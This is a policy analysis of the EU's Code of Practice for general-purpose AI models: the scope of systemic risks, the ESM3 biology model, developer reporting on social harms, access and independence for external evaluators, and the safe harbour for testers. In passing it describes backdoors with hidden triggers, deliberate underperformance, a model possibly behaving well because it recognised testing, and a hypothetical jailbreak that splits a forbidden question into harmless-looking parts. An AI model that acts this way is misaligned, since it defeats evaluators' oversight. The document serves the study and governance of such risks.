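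*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Commission Executive Vice-President Virkkunen, opposed making it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and the risk of sexual images of children and non-consenting adults. CAIDP, a policy group that belonged to three of the working groups, said the draft had moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

According to Torchio and Goodger, developers, particularly foreign ones, strongly opposed strict measures on risk and copyright and repeatedly said that they might not sign the Code. ALLAI objects that the late stages of drafting included several closed workshops with developers and few open rounds of comment. Neither account shows that a particular company got discrimination removed from the main list, and the chairs give a legal reason for a narrow scope. In their statement on the final Code, published on the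 Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they say that the Act's definition centres on risks "specific to capabilities" at the level of the most advanced models. They urged the Commission to say clearly that the duties cover only such risks. They also acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints.

The final Code dropped the optional list, and critics welcomed this. ALLAI says that the text no longer treats risks to fundamental rights as secondary. This is true of the wording, since a developer must now draw on discrimination as an example, which the third draft had made optional. The practical difference may be small, because the developer still applies the test of whether a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, which CDT had attacked in March. Torchio and Goodger want the AI Office to add discrimination when it next revises the appendix. The appendix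 already gives non-discrimination as an example, so the revision would make a difference only if it put discrimination among the specified risks.

### A biology model outside the rules

A risk can also go unassessed because the rules don't cover the model that poses it. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that this has happened with ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. This could help scientists develop vaccines and treatments, but the researchers worry that it could also help someone develop a biological weapon. They compared the model's abilities with a seven-step account of a biological attack, from intention to release, and judged that it could make four of the steps easier.

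The duties on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, and ESM3, which produces amino acid sequences and three-dimensional protein structures, does not seem to meet the language criterion in the Commission's guidelines. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that "language" in the guidelines means human language, noting that the guidelines give models of physical systems as an example of what is not covered. Oddly, a developer that has signed the Code must therefore assess whether its advanced chatbot could help with biological weapons, while the developer of a specialised biology model has no such duty.

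The exclusion is uncertain, because the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment. Under one of the Act's recitals, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general, and the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion. The criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk also mention biological sequences as a type of input and output. The Commission could therefore classify ESM3 as general-purpose and then designate it, even though its training used less than 10^25 operations. Qureshi and colleagues consider this the easiest short-term remedy and would combine it with new guidelines. Amending the Act to let the Commission designate specialised models directly would be more robust but take much longer.

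Their case that ESM3 is dangerous is weaker than their legal argument. They ran no experiments and rated the steps by their own judgement, using the model's documentation. They acknowledge that getting materials and laboratory access remains a serious obstacle for an attacker. They also cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

Their training compute figure for the smallest version, the only one that anyone can download, is also doubtful. They put it at 1.07 × 10^24 operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of training data. For 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they cite, that gives about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, so the model would have had to go through its data about 165 times to reach their figure. If the figure is actually for the largest version, the smallest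 may fall short of the guidelines' compute threshold as well as their language criterion.

The systemic-risk rules do not oblige ESM3's developer to find out whether the model is dangerous, so the legal gap exists even if the model is harmless.

### What developers report about social harms

When developers choose freely, they publish little about many of the harms that the Code leaves to their judgement. The best evidence comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), for which Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. Anka Reuel, one of the lead authors, was a vice-chair of the working groups that wrote the Code's safety chapter.

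The researchers looked at seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on how much detail it gave about each topic. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result without much explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the result properly.

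Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. In the reports that large companies published with their models, Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and Mistral 0.32. Sensitive content got the most attention. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators.

Part of the gap between developers and outsiders comes from how the researchers collected their sources. They searched for outside studies on these seven topics and kept only peer-reviewed papers, and they also included public leaderboards. A paper found by searching for bias will naturally cover bias in detail. Developers' reports were included whatever they covered, and scored zero on any topic they left out. The comparison therefore does not show that outsiders would do better if they had to assess every topic, but the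 developers' low scores are still informative on their own.

Reporting on some topics has also declined. The average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for its early models, including Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent one. The overall trend for bias is less steady. The average score was 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the third, but each quarter has so few models that a handful of releases can change the average.

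The interviews suggest why companies leave some risks out of their evaluations and reports. One company representative said that bias was "not a priority right now" in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often happen only if they help to sell the product, affect business figures or are required by regulation. Another said that companies do not report on environmental impact because they do not want to look bad. Ten interviews cannot show how common these motives are. But a lack of methods does not easily explain the fall in environmental reporting, since companies had published such figures before.

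Reuel and colleagues measured what developers published, which may be less than what they tested, and did not judge the quality of the tests. They collected the reports between July and October 2025, so most predate the Act's duties for general-purpose models. They also left out topics such as biological weapons, so their results don't cover the Code's four specified risks. Developers' reporting on those risks was also incomplete. The Georgetown research centre CSET (2025) cites a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The Code's automatic list should improve this reporting among signatories, but it gives them much less reason to report on the topics that Reuel and colleagues examined.

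### Should developers have to assess more?

A short list of risks has practical advantages. Assessing each risk takes skilled people's time, so a company that had to assess twenty might do it badly for all of them. The AI Office would also have to check twenty sets of results for every model. If the worst outcome of one risk is a pandemic, it makes sense to examine that risk first.

Some harms are also hard to measure in a model by itself. Whether a model discriminates against job applicants depends on the task and information the recruitment software gives it, and on whether a person reviews its answer. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that bias is "very contextual" and that no evaluations for it exist. The second draft of the Code based its main list of risks partly on whether a developer could meaningfully assess the risk and whether anyone had already shown how. These criteria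 keep developers from producing meaningless scores, but they also favour risks that researchers have already studied. Developers with no duty to assess a risk have less reason to fund methods for measuring it.

The fact that risks depend on how a model is used is a better argument for sharing the assessment between the model's developer and the companies building on it than for leaving the developer out. A recruitment company can test its own product, but it usually cannot see or change how the developer trained the model. If the same bias reaches hundreds of products, testing for it once at the source would be cheaper than leaving every customer to find it. That test would miss some harms that appear only in use, so the companies building on the model would still have to look for those.

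The legal argument for a narrow scope is strong, but it does not settle every case. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and a voluntary code cannot change that definition. But the definition also mentions public health and fundamental rights, and the recital that explains it lists harmful bias and discrimination. CDT argues that the drafters should have considered the scale at which these models spread existing harms, since under the Act, systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. It also cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against it. If that finding holds for current models, at least some discrimination gets worse with capability and could count as specific to high-impact capabilities, though only if "specific" is read loosely.

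A developer that relies on tests before release to decide which risks to assess will tend to find concentrated harms and miss those spread thinly over many people, even when the total damage is large. Suppose that 50 million people use a chatbot and that it seriously worsens the mental health of one in 10,000. That is 5,000 people, yet a study of 2,000 users would have about an 82% chance of finding no case. A developer could run the study honestly and conclude that there was nothing to assess. Hacking ability is easier to test because a single successful attempt is visible and the testers can repeat it.

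The developer's power to leave out a risk matters more because no one else routinely checks its decision. CDT noted that the third draft of the Code did not require outside assessors to look beyond the risks that the developer had identified. The final Code still puts identification before evaluation, since model evaluations are part of the analysis of each identified risk. The Code also requires open-ended testing, which might reveal something unexpected, but the developer decides what to do with the result. The AI Office is better placed to object because, as Torchio and Goodger point out, the developer must document in its Model Report how it identified the risks. But Measure 2.1 does not require the developer to explain why it rejected each risk, so the AI Office may have to notice an omission itself and ask about it.

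## Outside evaluators chosen by the developer before release

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* normally requires a signatory to have "independent external evaluators" test its model before release, as well as doing its own evaluations (Appendix 3.5). The external evaluators cover each systemic risk that the developer has identified, so they have no mandate to examine a risk the developer has already dropped.

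The developer finds the evaluators, agrees terms with them and decides what to do with their findings. It must tell the AI Office in its Model Report what access and resources the evaluators had, and whether and how their input affected the decision to release. The evaluators cannot veto the release. Even after an alarming result, the developer can judge the risk acceptable, as long as it can justify this to the AI Office.

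### Who can be an evaluator

To qualify, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk being evaluated and experience testing models. They also need proper information security and must agree to protect any commercially confidential information they need to see. For test teams in general, Appendix 3.4 suggests qualifications such as a relevant PhD, a published test method that other researchers use, or three years' work in the field.

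The Code's glossary defines independence as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer or its associated companies. Evaluators must also be free from the developer's control in reaching their conclusions, with contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom. The definition does not prevent a developer from choosing or paying its evaluators, and it leaves open how large a fee must be to create dependence.

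### Models excused from outside testing

A developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so it might need outsiders for cyber offence but not for biological weapons. Meeting this standard also excuses the developer from giving evaluators free access after release.

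A model can qualify as a safe reference under Appendix 2 if it has passed the Code's full assessment and its Model Report has gone to the AI Office, or if it was on the market before the safety chapter was published on 10 July 2025. The developer must also know the model well, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

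This makes the exemption wide, because a developer can skip outside testing of a model on the basis of an earlier one that no outsider ever tested. The condition about other grounds for concern gives some protection, but people are less likely to have found such grounds in a model that nobody examined closely.

The new model also has to meet three conditions:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
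- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could expect to make the new model materially riskier.

Flagship models are unlikely to meet the second condition when compared with a reference model from before July 2025, because abilities have grown too fast. METR's standard estimate of the length of task an OpenAI model can complete rose about fourfold from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which are newer than the Code. The old reference models are more useful for smaller and cheaper models, which may still have many users.

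The two models can also look equally capable on a benchmark so easy that both score 98%, even when the newer one is much better at harder tasks. The Code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should rule out one this easy, but the developer chooses which ones to use.

Small increases could also add up. If each new version scored two points higher than the last, and the developer treated each step as minor, the model would score ten points above the original after five updates. Whether the Code allows this depends on whether an exempt model can serve as a reference for later versions. To serve as one, a model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and Appendix 2 describes exempt models as having skipped parts of it. This suggests that the developer must always compare a new version with a model that was fully assessed or that predates the Code, though the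 text does not make this explicit.

If the reference model later loses its status, for instance because someone discovers a danger in it, the developer has six months to find another reference model or carry out the assessments it skipped. During that time, the newer model can stay on the market without an outside test, unless the developer finds its risks unacceptable.

Some exemption of this kind is reasonable because developers update their models often, and requiring new outside tests after every small change would use up the time of the few qualified evaluators. This reason is much stronger for updates to a model that outsiders have already tested than for models whose only reference model is an old one.

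### When the developer finds no evaluator

The second exemption applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must have started the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then treat the lack of outside tests as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not quantify that uncertainty, so one developer might double its safety margin while another might argue that its own tests were thorough enough to justify only a small adjustment.

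The Code's figure for testing is also 20 business days. A hypothetical calendar for early 2027, ignoring public holidays, shows how the two periods would affect a release.

| Step | Business days | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Public call for evaluators | 20 (Code's example) | 4–29 January |
| Selection, contracts and background checks | 10 (assumed) | 1–12 February |
| Outside testing | 20 (Code's example) | 15 February–12 March |
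| Considering the results and finishing the Model Report | 5 (assumed) | 15–19 March |
| Earliest release | – | 22 March |

That is eleven weeks, though the developer can run the call while it is still training the model. It needs a nearly finished version only for the last five weeks, and a developer with a standing agreement can skip the search. A developer that begins looking six weeks before a fixed launch date cannot fit in both 20-day periods. The Code requires an early search, so the AI Office would then have good reason to reject the exemption.

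A search for evaluators that failed because of the terms offered would be harder to judge. Suppose a developer offers one week of access and a strict confidentiality agreement, and every evaluator declines. The developer has searched and found none, but might have found one by offering better terms. The Code requires developers to give the evaluators they appoint adequate access and time, but it does not address evaluators who decline an offer.

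### What evaluators receive

Outside evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of resources as the developer's own test teams. Appendix 3.4 lists adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and relevant information such as earlier test results and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user writes anything). Evaluators also need engineering support and enough computing power for long and repeated tests. Where appropriate, they get the model's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and data on its internal workings.

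The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' express permission. If the developer could watch the tests, it might prepare its defence before the evaluators had finished, or tune the model to their questions.

Most of the rest depends on what counts as "adequate" or "appropriate". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* defines three access levels (AL1 to AL3) to clarify these terms. Jacob Charnock and colleagues based the levels on published accounts of outside tests and on research into what deeper access reveals. Each level includes everything in the one before.

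| Level | Access to the model | Information | What evaluators can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Questions and answers, chains of thought, versions without refusals, filters switched on or off | System prompt, broad description of training topics, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Find obvious weaknesses and give basic assurance |
| AL2, grey-box | Further training on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, filter responses | Detailed test methods, settings used when the model runs | Draw out hidden abilities, measure them more precisely and attack safeguards more effectively |
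| AL3, white-box | Full view of internal calculations, full access to safety filters, custom training methods | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | Look for deliberate underperformance and behaviour that ordinary questions miss |

The time frame is at least 20 business days for the first two levels and longer for the third.

Deeper access can save evaluators a lot of time. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. With black-box access, an evaluator would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. At AL2, the evaluator can see how likely the model was to choose each word and calculate the probability of that answer directly, though only for wordings they think of checking.

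When a model fails to answer a question about a pathogen, it may lack the information or be refusing. Further training, or fine-tuning, can help evaluators tell which, and a version without refusals, which is part of AL1, can often settle it. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't, which gives a better estimate of what a determined attacker could get from the model.

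Some problems, such as backdoors, are very hard to find without white-box access. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a secret trigger. An evaluator could read every document about the model and ask it thousands of questions without finding the trigger. Researchers have used white-box methods to uncover hidden behaviours in open models, but as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried them on a closed model.

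The three kinds of resource also affect one another. A long technical report is little use to a team that has only a week to read it and test the model. Deeper access can partly make up for a short test, since evaluators who can see the model's word probabilities need fewer samples to get precise results.

### Is black-box access enough for the Code?

Under the Code's glossary, a measure can be "appropriate" if it follows best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to their three levels, AL1 to AL3. They regard AL1 as the minimum, suitable for minor updates and low-risk models. AL2 would suit a model with significantly greater abilities, and AL3 would suit an even larger increase or a release decision that depends on the outside tests.

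AL1 may be too low a minimum. Outside evaluators work under the same appendix as the developer's staff, and that appendix requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation. If fine-tuning is part of the state of the art, as the AL2 category implies, a team without fine-tuning access may be unable to carry out the evaluation the Code describes. Charnock and colleagues warn that following best practice, or even the state of the art, is not necessarily enough to comply.

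Another difficulty with relying on best practice is that the Code defines it as what developers of these models accept as the best available methods, so the standard could fall if all of them gave outsiders less access. The explicit figure of 20 business days is harder to weaken this way.

Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for leading developers. They based their access levels on public information, so some evaluators may already have more access than is publicly known. They expect the levels to change as practice changes.

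### The security costs of access

Developers worry that deeper access will lead to leaks or theft. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators could work out details of a model's design from its word probabilities, or misuse a version without safeguards. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) map these risks in more detail in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They work with RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI companies. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project. The study still argues against blanket restrictions.

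It rates the risks of each type of access as low, medium or high. Reading a model's internals carries a high risk of theft, because someone could copy the weights. Changing the internals is the most dangerous overall, since an attacker could remove safeguards or insert a backdoor. Asking the model questions is among the safest types of access, but still carries a medium risk of theft, because a competitor can train its own model on large numbers of answers. Any paying customer can try this once the model is on sale, so only part of the risk comes from admitting evaluators.

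The study's closest example of a leak through outside researchers is Meta's LLaMA. Meta gave the model to approved researchers in February 2023, and all of it, including the weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that many of their other examples do not come from outside evaluations, that some threats are hypothetical, and that their ratings are only indicative.

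The two papers seem to disagree about AL2. Charnock and colleagues think it is unlikely to create significant security risks, while the RUSI study puts fine-tuning in its most dangerous category, alongside full power to alter a model. The difference matters less if evaluators work on the developer's servers and fine-tune a separate copy that the developer later deletes. They could not then change the model that the public uses or take the weights away. Someone might still misuse the copy, but automatically expiring accounts and limits on what evaluators can export would reduce that risk. Both papers recommend controls of this kind.

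The RUSI study also recommends that developers log and review evaluators' sessions to detect theft. This conflicts with Appendix 3.5 of the Code, which requires a developer to get the evaluators' express permission before storing or analysing their test inputs and outputs. Developers and evaluators could agree to record who logged in and how much data left the system, without recording the questions. The Code also allows background checks on people who get access to unreleased weights.

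How much access is worth the risk depends on the evaluator's task. According to Hurel and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives outside assessors three functions: confirming that the developer's evaluations are sound, testing its claims with independent methods, and adding to its capacity. An assessor could do much of the first using test records, without access to the weights, but the second often requires access to the model itself. The Forum sees these functions as a complement to internal testing, and none of them includes choosing which risks matter.

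### What evaluators have received so far

In 2025 Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, at most a quarter of the Code's 20 business days. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 also had one week, but that model came out before the Code. Charnock and colleagues found no leading developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days.

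Apollo was concerned that Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might be partly due to the model recognising that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full internal reports and transcripts would help evaluators distinguish genuine good behaviour from behaviour that depends on this recognition. A team with a week of black-box access has little chance of making that distinction.

Some evaluators have had deeper access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its American counterpart several versions of their safety filters, with details of how the filters worked, their known vulnerabilities and the scores they assigned. OpenAI has also provided fine-tuning on custom data, which belongs to AL2. In another case, OpenAI gave METR the useful assurance that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings, but METR could not verify this.

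Hurel and colleagues report that the UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, so outside testing is no longer rare. But they also cite research in which some companies were fairly open while others gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. Most of this evidence predates the Commission's enforcement powers, and practice may have improved since.

More time and access would not make the results fully reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from these tests beyond the settings in which they were run. Anka Reuel said that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

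### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Both companies had had incidents in which their AI systems behaved unexpectedly. Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR described the steps as voluntary and reported that evaluators have little bargaining power because there are no uniform rules.

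The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out what would make such arrangements credible. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with the companies. AI companies should not own or govern them. Developers should bring in several organisations and let them say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. Evaluators should also be open about their methods and the terms of their access.

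Later arrangements met some of these conditions better than others. Anthropic's choice of Accenture, its partner in a joint business group, seems to fall short of the condition on commercial ties. OpenAI's November agreements do better on the number of evaluators and, at least for Apollo, on editorial control. Apollo's four months inside the company are also more than four times as long as the Code's testing period.

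Embedded evaluators can learn things that no test of a model would reveal, such as how staff respond to warnings or why they judged a risk not worth assessing. But Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluations of the model for each systemic risk. A four-month study of a company's monitoring would not meet this requirement unless the same team, or another outside team, also ran those evaluations. The AI Office has started to look at embedded evaluations, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop on them asks experts for their views.

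### The AI Office's plan to score evaluators

Developers first judge whether an evaluator is qualified and independent, but the AI Office wants a way to check their judgement. On 12 June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on requirements for evaluators whom developers engage under the Code. The workshop did not cover the experts whom the Commission appoints for its own evaluations.

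The AI Office presented its proposal online on 15 July. It had selected 20 organisations for their experience in evaluating models or work on AI governance, and 19 took part. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, the aim is to develop at least parts of a system for scoring evaluators. Qualification would cover knowledge of the risk and skill in testing models. Independence would mean freedom from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence, much as it does in the Code's glossary.

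Participants responded well to the proposal overall, but they raised concerns, asked for clarification of the scoring system, and suggested how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office answered them in a written report that gives its current views. It may revise these views as the field develops, and the scores are not yet binding.

The Code's definition requires evaluators to have no dependence, whereas a score can show degrees of independence. Scoring could be an improvement, because few evaluators have no connection to the industry. But if the AI Office combined all the criteria into one total, great technical skill could compensate for a conflict of interest. A separate minimum score for independence would prevent that.

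### Can an evaluator the developer chose be independent?

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare AI evaluators to Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. They also cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives biased findings in favour of management. AI evaluators face similar pressures because a developer may pay them, choose them and control whether they get access at all. The AI Office's criteria are better suited to addressing payment than selection or access.

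Scoring financial independence should identify an evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer, but it could miss a large company with a different kind of interest. Anthropic's fees are probably a small part of Accenture's revenue, so Accenture might not count as financially dependent, even though it has a joint business with Anthropic to protect. A small non-profit that relied on a single grant from a developer could score worse, even with no other connection to the company. The open letter's condition about other significant business covers Accenture's situation more directly.

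Personal interests are harder to detect. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators may hold shares in AI companies, particularly if they used to work for one, or may later accept a job at a company they assessed. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The AI Office could close such gaps by asking about individual staff and donors as well as the organisation's accounts.

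A developer that chooses its evaluator can influence the findings even if nobody has a financial conflict of interest. Suppose ten qualified organisations are all honest but differ in how cautious they are. A developer that knows their earlier reports can pick the one most likely to write a reassuring report, without putting any pressure on it. A scoring system can exclude unsuitable candidates, but the developer still chooses among the rest. Requiring several evaluators would help, as long as the developer could not pick the least cautious ones.

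Control over access is the hardest problem for the criteria. An evaluator that wants to test the next model has a reason not to offend the developer, as METR's Hugging Face investigators acknowledged. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with developers using future access as leverage. Read literally, the Code's ban on "operational dependence" would disqualify almost every outside evaluator, because none can test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. The AI Office will need a narrower reading, which may not cover an evaluator's need for another invitation.

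Contracts can at least protect evaluators' conclusions. If a developer can block conclusions that rely on non-public information, as METR said OpenAI legally could, it is hard to call the evaluator free from the developer's control. The Code tries to let evaluators control the publication of their findings, within the limits of confidentiality. Evaluators can also tell the AI Office directly what access they had, rather than leave this to the developer's Model Report.

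An evaluator with some ties to a developer can still be useful. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025), a paper on outside assessment, lists different methods as a benefit of such assessment, alongside independence. A team that brings a new test may find a dangerous ability whoever pays for it, and METR and Redwood found real weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring under terms OpenAI had agreed to. An evaluator's ties matter more when the result is reassuring, because readers cannot easily tell whether the evaluator found no problem or was less willing to look for one.

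Stricter criteria would also exclude some people with the right skills, because many of them have worked for AI companies. With fewer evaluators to choose from, more developers could truthfully report that they had found nobody suitable, and the second exemption would let them release their models without an outside test. If the AI Office raises the standard for independence, it will also have to look more closely at how hard developers searched and what terms they offered.

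## Independent testing after release, and protection for those who do it

Outside testing does not have to end when a model goes on sale. Under Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory must keep gathering information about the risks of a released model. To help with this, it must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to:

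- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question;
- that version's chains of thought, if available;
- the matching version with the fewest safeguards against that risk, if one exists, and its chains of thought, if available.

The Code comes closest to giving researchers access in its rules on testing after release. Before release, the developer looks for evaluators itself, but for testing after release it must publish "suitable criteria for assessing applications", so a university group unknown to the company can apply. The criteria and the number of evaluators can differ for each item on the list, so a developer could give many evaluators access to the public version but only a few access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

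Access to the version with the fewest safeguards helps evaluators tell refusals from gaps in the model's knowledge, as it does before release. Suppose a researcher asks a public model 100 questions about making a pathogen more dangerous and gets five useful answers. If the version with the fewest safeguards answers 80, the safeguards are blocking a dangerous ability, and anyone who gets around them gains a lot. If it answers eight, the model has little dangerous ability for the safeguards to block.

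The developer can provide access online, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the model's weights. The measure does not mention fine-tuning the model or inspecting its internals, so unless the weights are public, evaluators may get only black-box access.

A developer with a similarly safe or safer model is exempt from Measure 3.5, just as it is exempt from outside testing before release. But a developer that released a model without outside tests because it found nobody suitable must still offer access afterwards.

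The rules on how a developer may monitor evaluators are looser after release than before. The developer may look at their results without permission, but only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it may not train its models on the tests unless the evaluators agree. Seeing the results helps it repair a dangerous flaw quickly, but also means the developer could learn of an embarrassing result before the evaluators have finished checking it.

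Evaluators' findings can change the official assessment. If a finding seriously undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable, the developer must update its Model Report. The developer must also consider such findings when it next identifies risks. But, as before release, evaluators have no claim to access for studying a harm that the developer has dropped, such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

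### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer

According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), outside researchers who are accepted normally get $1,000 of free use of its standard models through the API, which lets their own software send requests to a model. They must work on AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers a high priority. The company sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. It reviews them once a month, can reject them for any reason and does not explain its decisions.

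The programme falls well short of Measure 3.5. Applicants get only the models that anyone can buy, because Anthropic reserves non-public versions for "a very limited number" of partners who test before release. Its stated criteria are little more than a choice of topics. Anthropic may have a separate arrangement for Measure 3.5, since it does not present the programme as its way of complying with the Code and last revised it substantially in July 2024, a year before the Code came out.

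The credits would pay for a modest set of questions but not for much work with agents, which can use a lot of text on a single task. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident used about 400 times as much free access, though to read transcripts rather than test a model.

Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* mentioned a special programme for researchers interested in safety and "societal impacts", and said the company had given access in select cases since 2022, before Claude was on sale. Free credits now go only to safety and alignment research. Someone studying discrimination can still buy access, but to get it free they would have to persuade Anthropic that the subject counts as safety.

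Anthropic also runs a four-month fellowship that pays and mentors researchers. The fellows work on projects that match the company's research priorities, mostly with public APIs and open models. The program produces published research, but the fellows do not choose their questions independently of the developer.

OpenAI has published less about how an outsider could apply. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the safety framework it has to write under the Code, says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", including independent evaluators. It contains no criteria for applications and no terms for access after release. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI's description of how it supports the Code, contains none either, though it mentions a Red Teaming Network of outside experts and a programme called Trusted Access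 for Cyber, which gives people who defend computer systems access to advanced models. OpenAI may have set out terms for Measure 3.5 elsewhere, but they are not in these two documents, where they would most naturally appear.

Testing after release matters particularly at OpenAI for harmful manipulation, one of the four specified risks. The company calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may deal with it better than evaluations beforehand. That view is reasonable because influence campaigns depend on how people use a model over time. But OpenAI observes that use through its own systems, and outsiders would need the kind of access Measure 3.5 describes to check how easily the model can help with a campaign.

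The same duty applies to the other signatories with systemic-risk models, including xAI.

### The Code's safe harbour

Measure 3.5 contains a safe harbour for evaluators. The developer promises not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against them for their testing or for publishing the results. For example, it cannot sue them over a critical paper or close their accounts because of it. Evaluators keep this protection as long as they meet five conditions, one of which is to follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure may not let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases.

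Suppose a university team has access under Measure 3.5 to test a model for biological risk. On Monday 6 September 2027, it discovers that splitting a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts gets past the public version's filters. The team repeats the test over the next few days and stops once it has enough answers to confirm the flaw. On Friday 10 September, it reports the flaw to the developer.

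The 30 business days begin when the developer learns of the findings. If counted from the following Monday, ignoring public holidays, they end on Friday 22 October. The developer has until then to improve its filters and ask the team to check the repair. The team can publish on Monday 25 October, whether or not the developer has fixed anything.

The team could lose its protection along the way, as these examples show.

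| What evaluators must do | What would lose them protection |
|---|---|
| Not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the developer expressly allows it | Flooding the service with requests until customers cannot use it |
| Not intentionally access, change or use sensitive user data in breach of EU law | Reading customers' private conversations to see who else has found the flaw |
| Not deliberately use their access to put public safety or security at serious risk | Passing the model's instructions to someone who wants to make the pathogen |
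| Not use the findings to threaten anyone | Demanding money to keep the flaw secret |
| Follow the developer's disclosure procedure | Posting the method online on 8 September, before telling the developer |

The conditions allow for honest mistakes. A test that crashes the service is still protected if the disruption was unintentional. If the team comes across a customer's data, it must keep only what it needs, share none of it and delete it as soon as the law allows. Telling the developer "we publish on 25 October" is not a threat if the date follows a policy agreed in advance.

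The condition about public safety is harder to apply. To test for biological risk, the team has to make the model produce dangerous answers, and a nervous company could call that a risk in itself. The better reading is that the danger depends on what the team does with the answers, since otherwise the team could hardly do the work it was given access to do. A written agreement beforehand on how to store the answers would be sensible.

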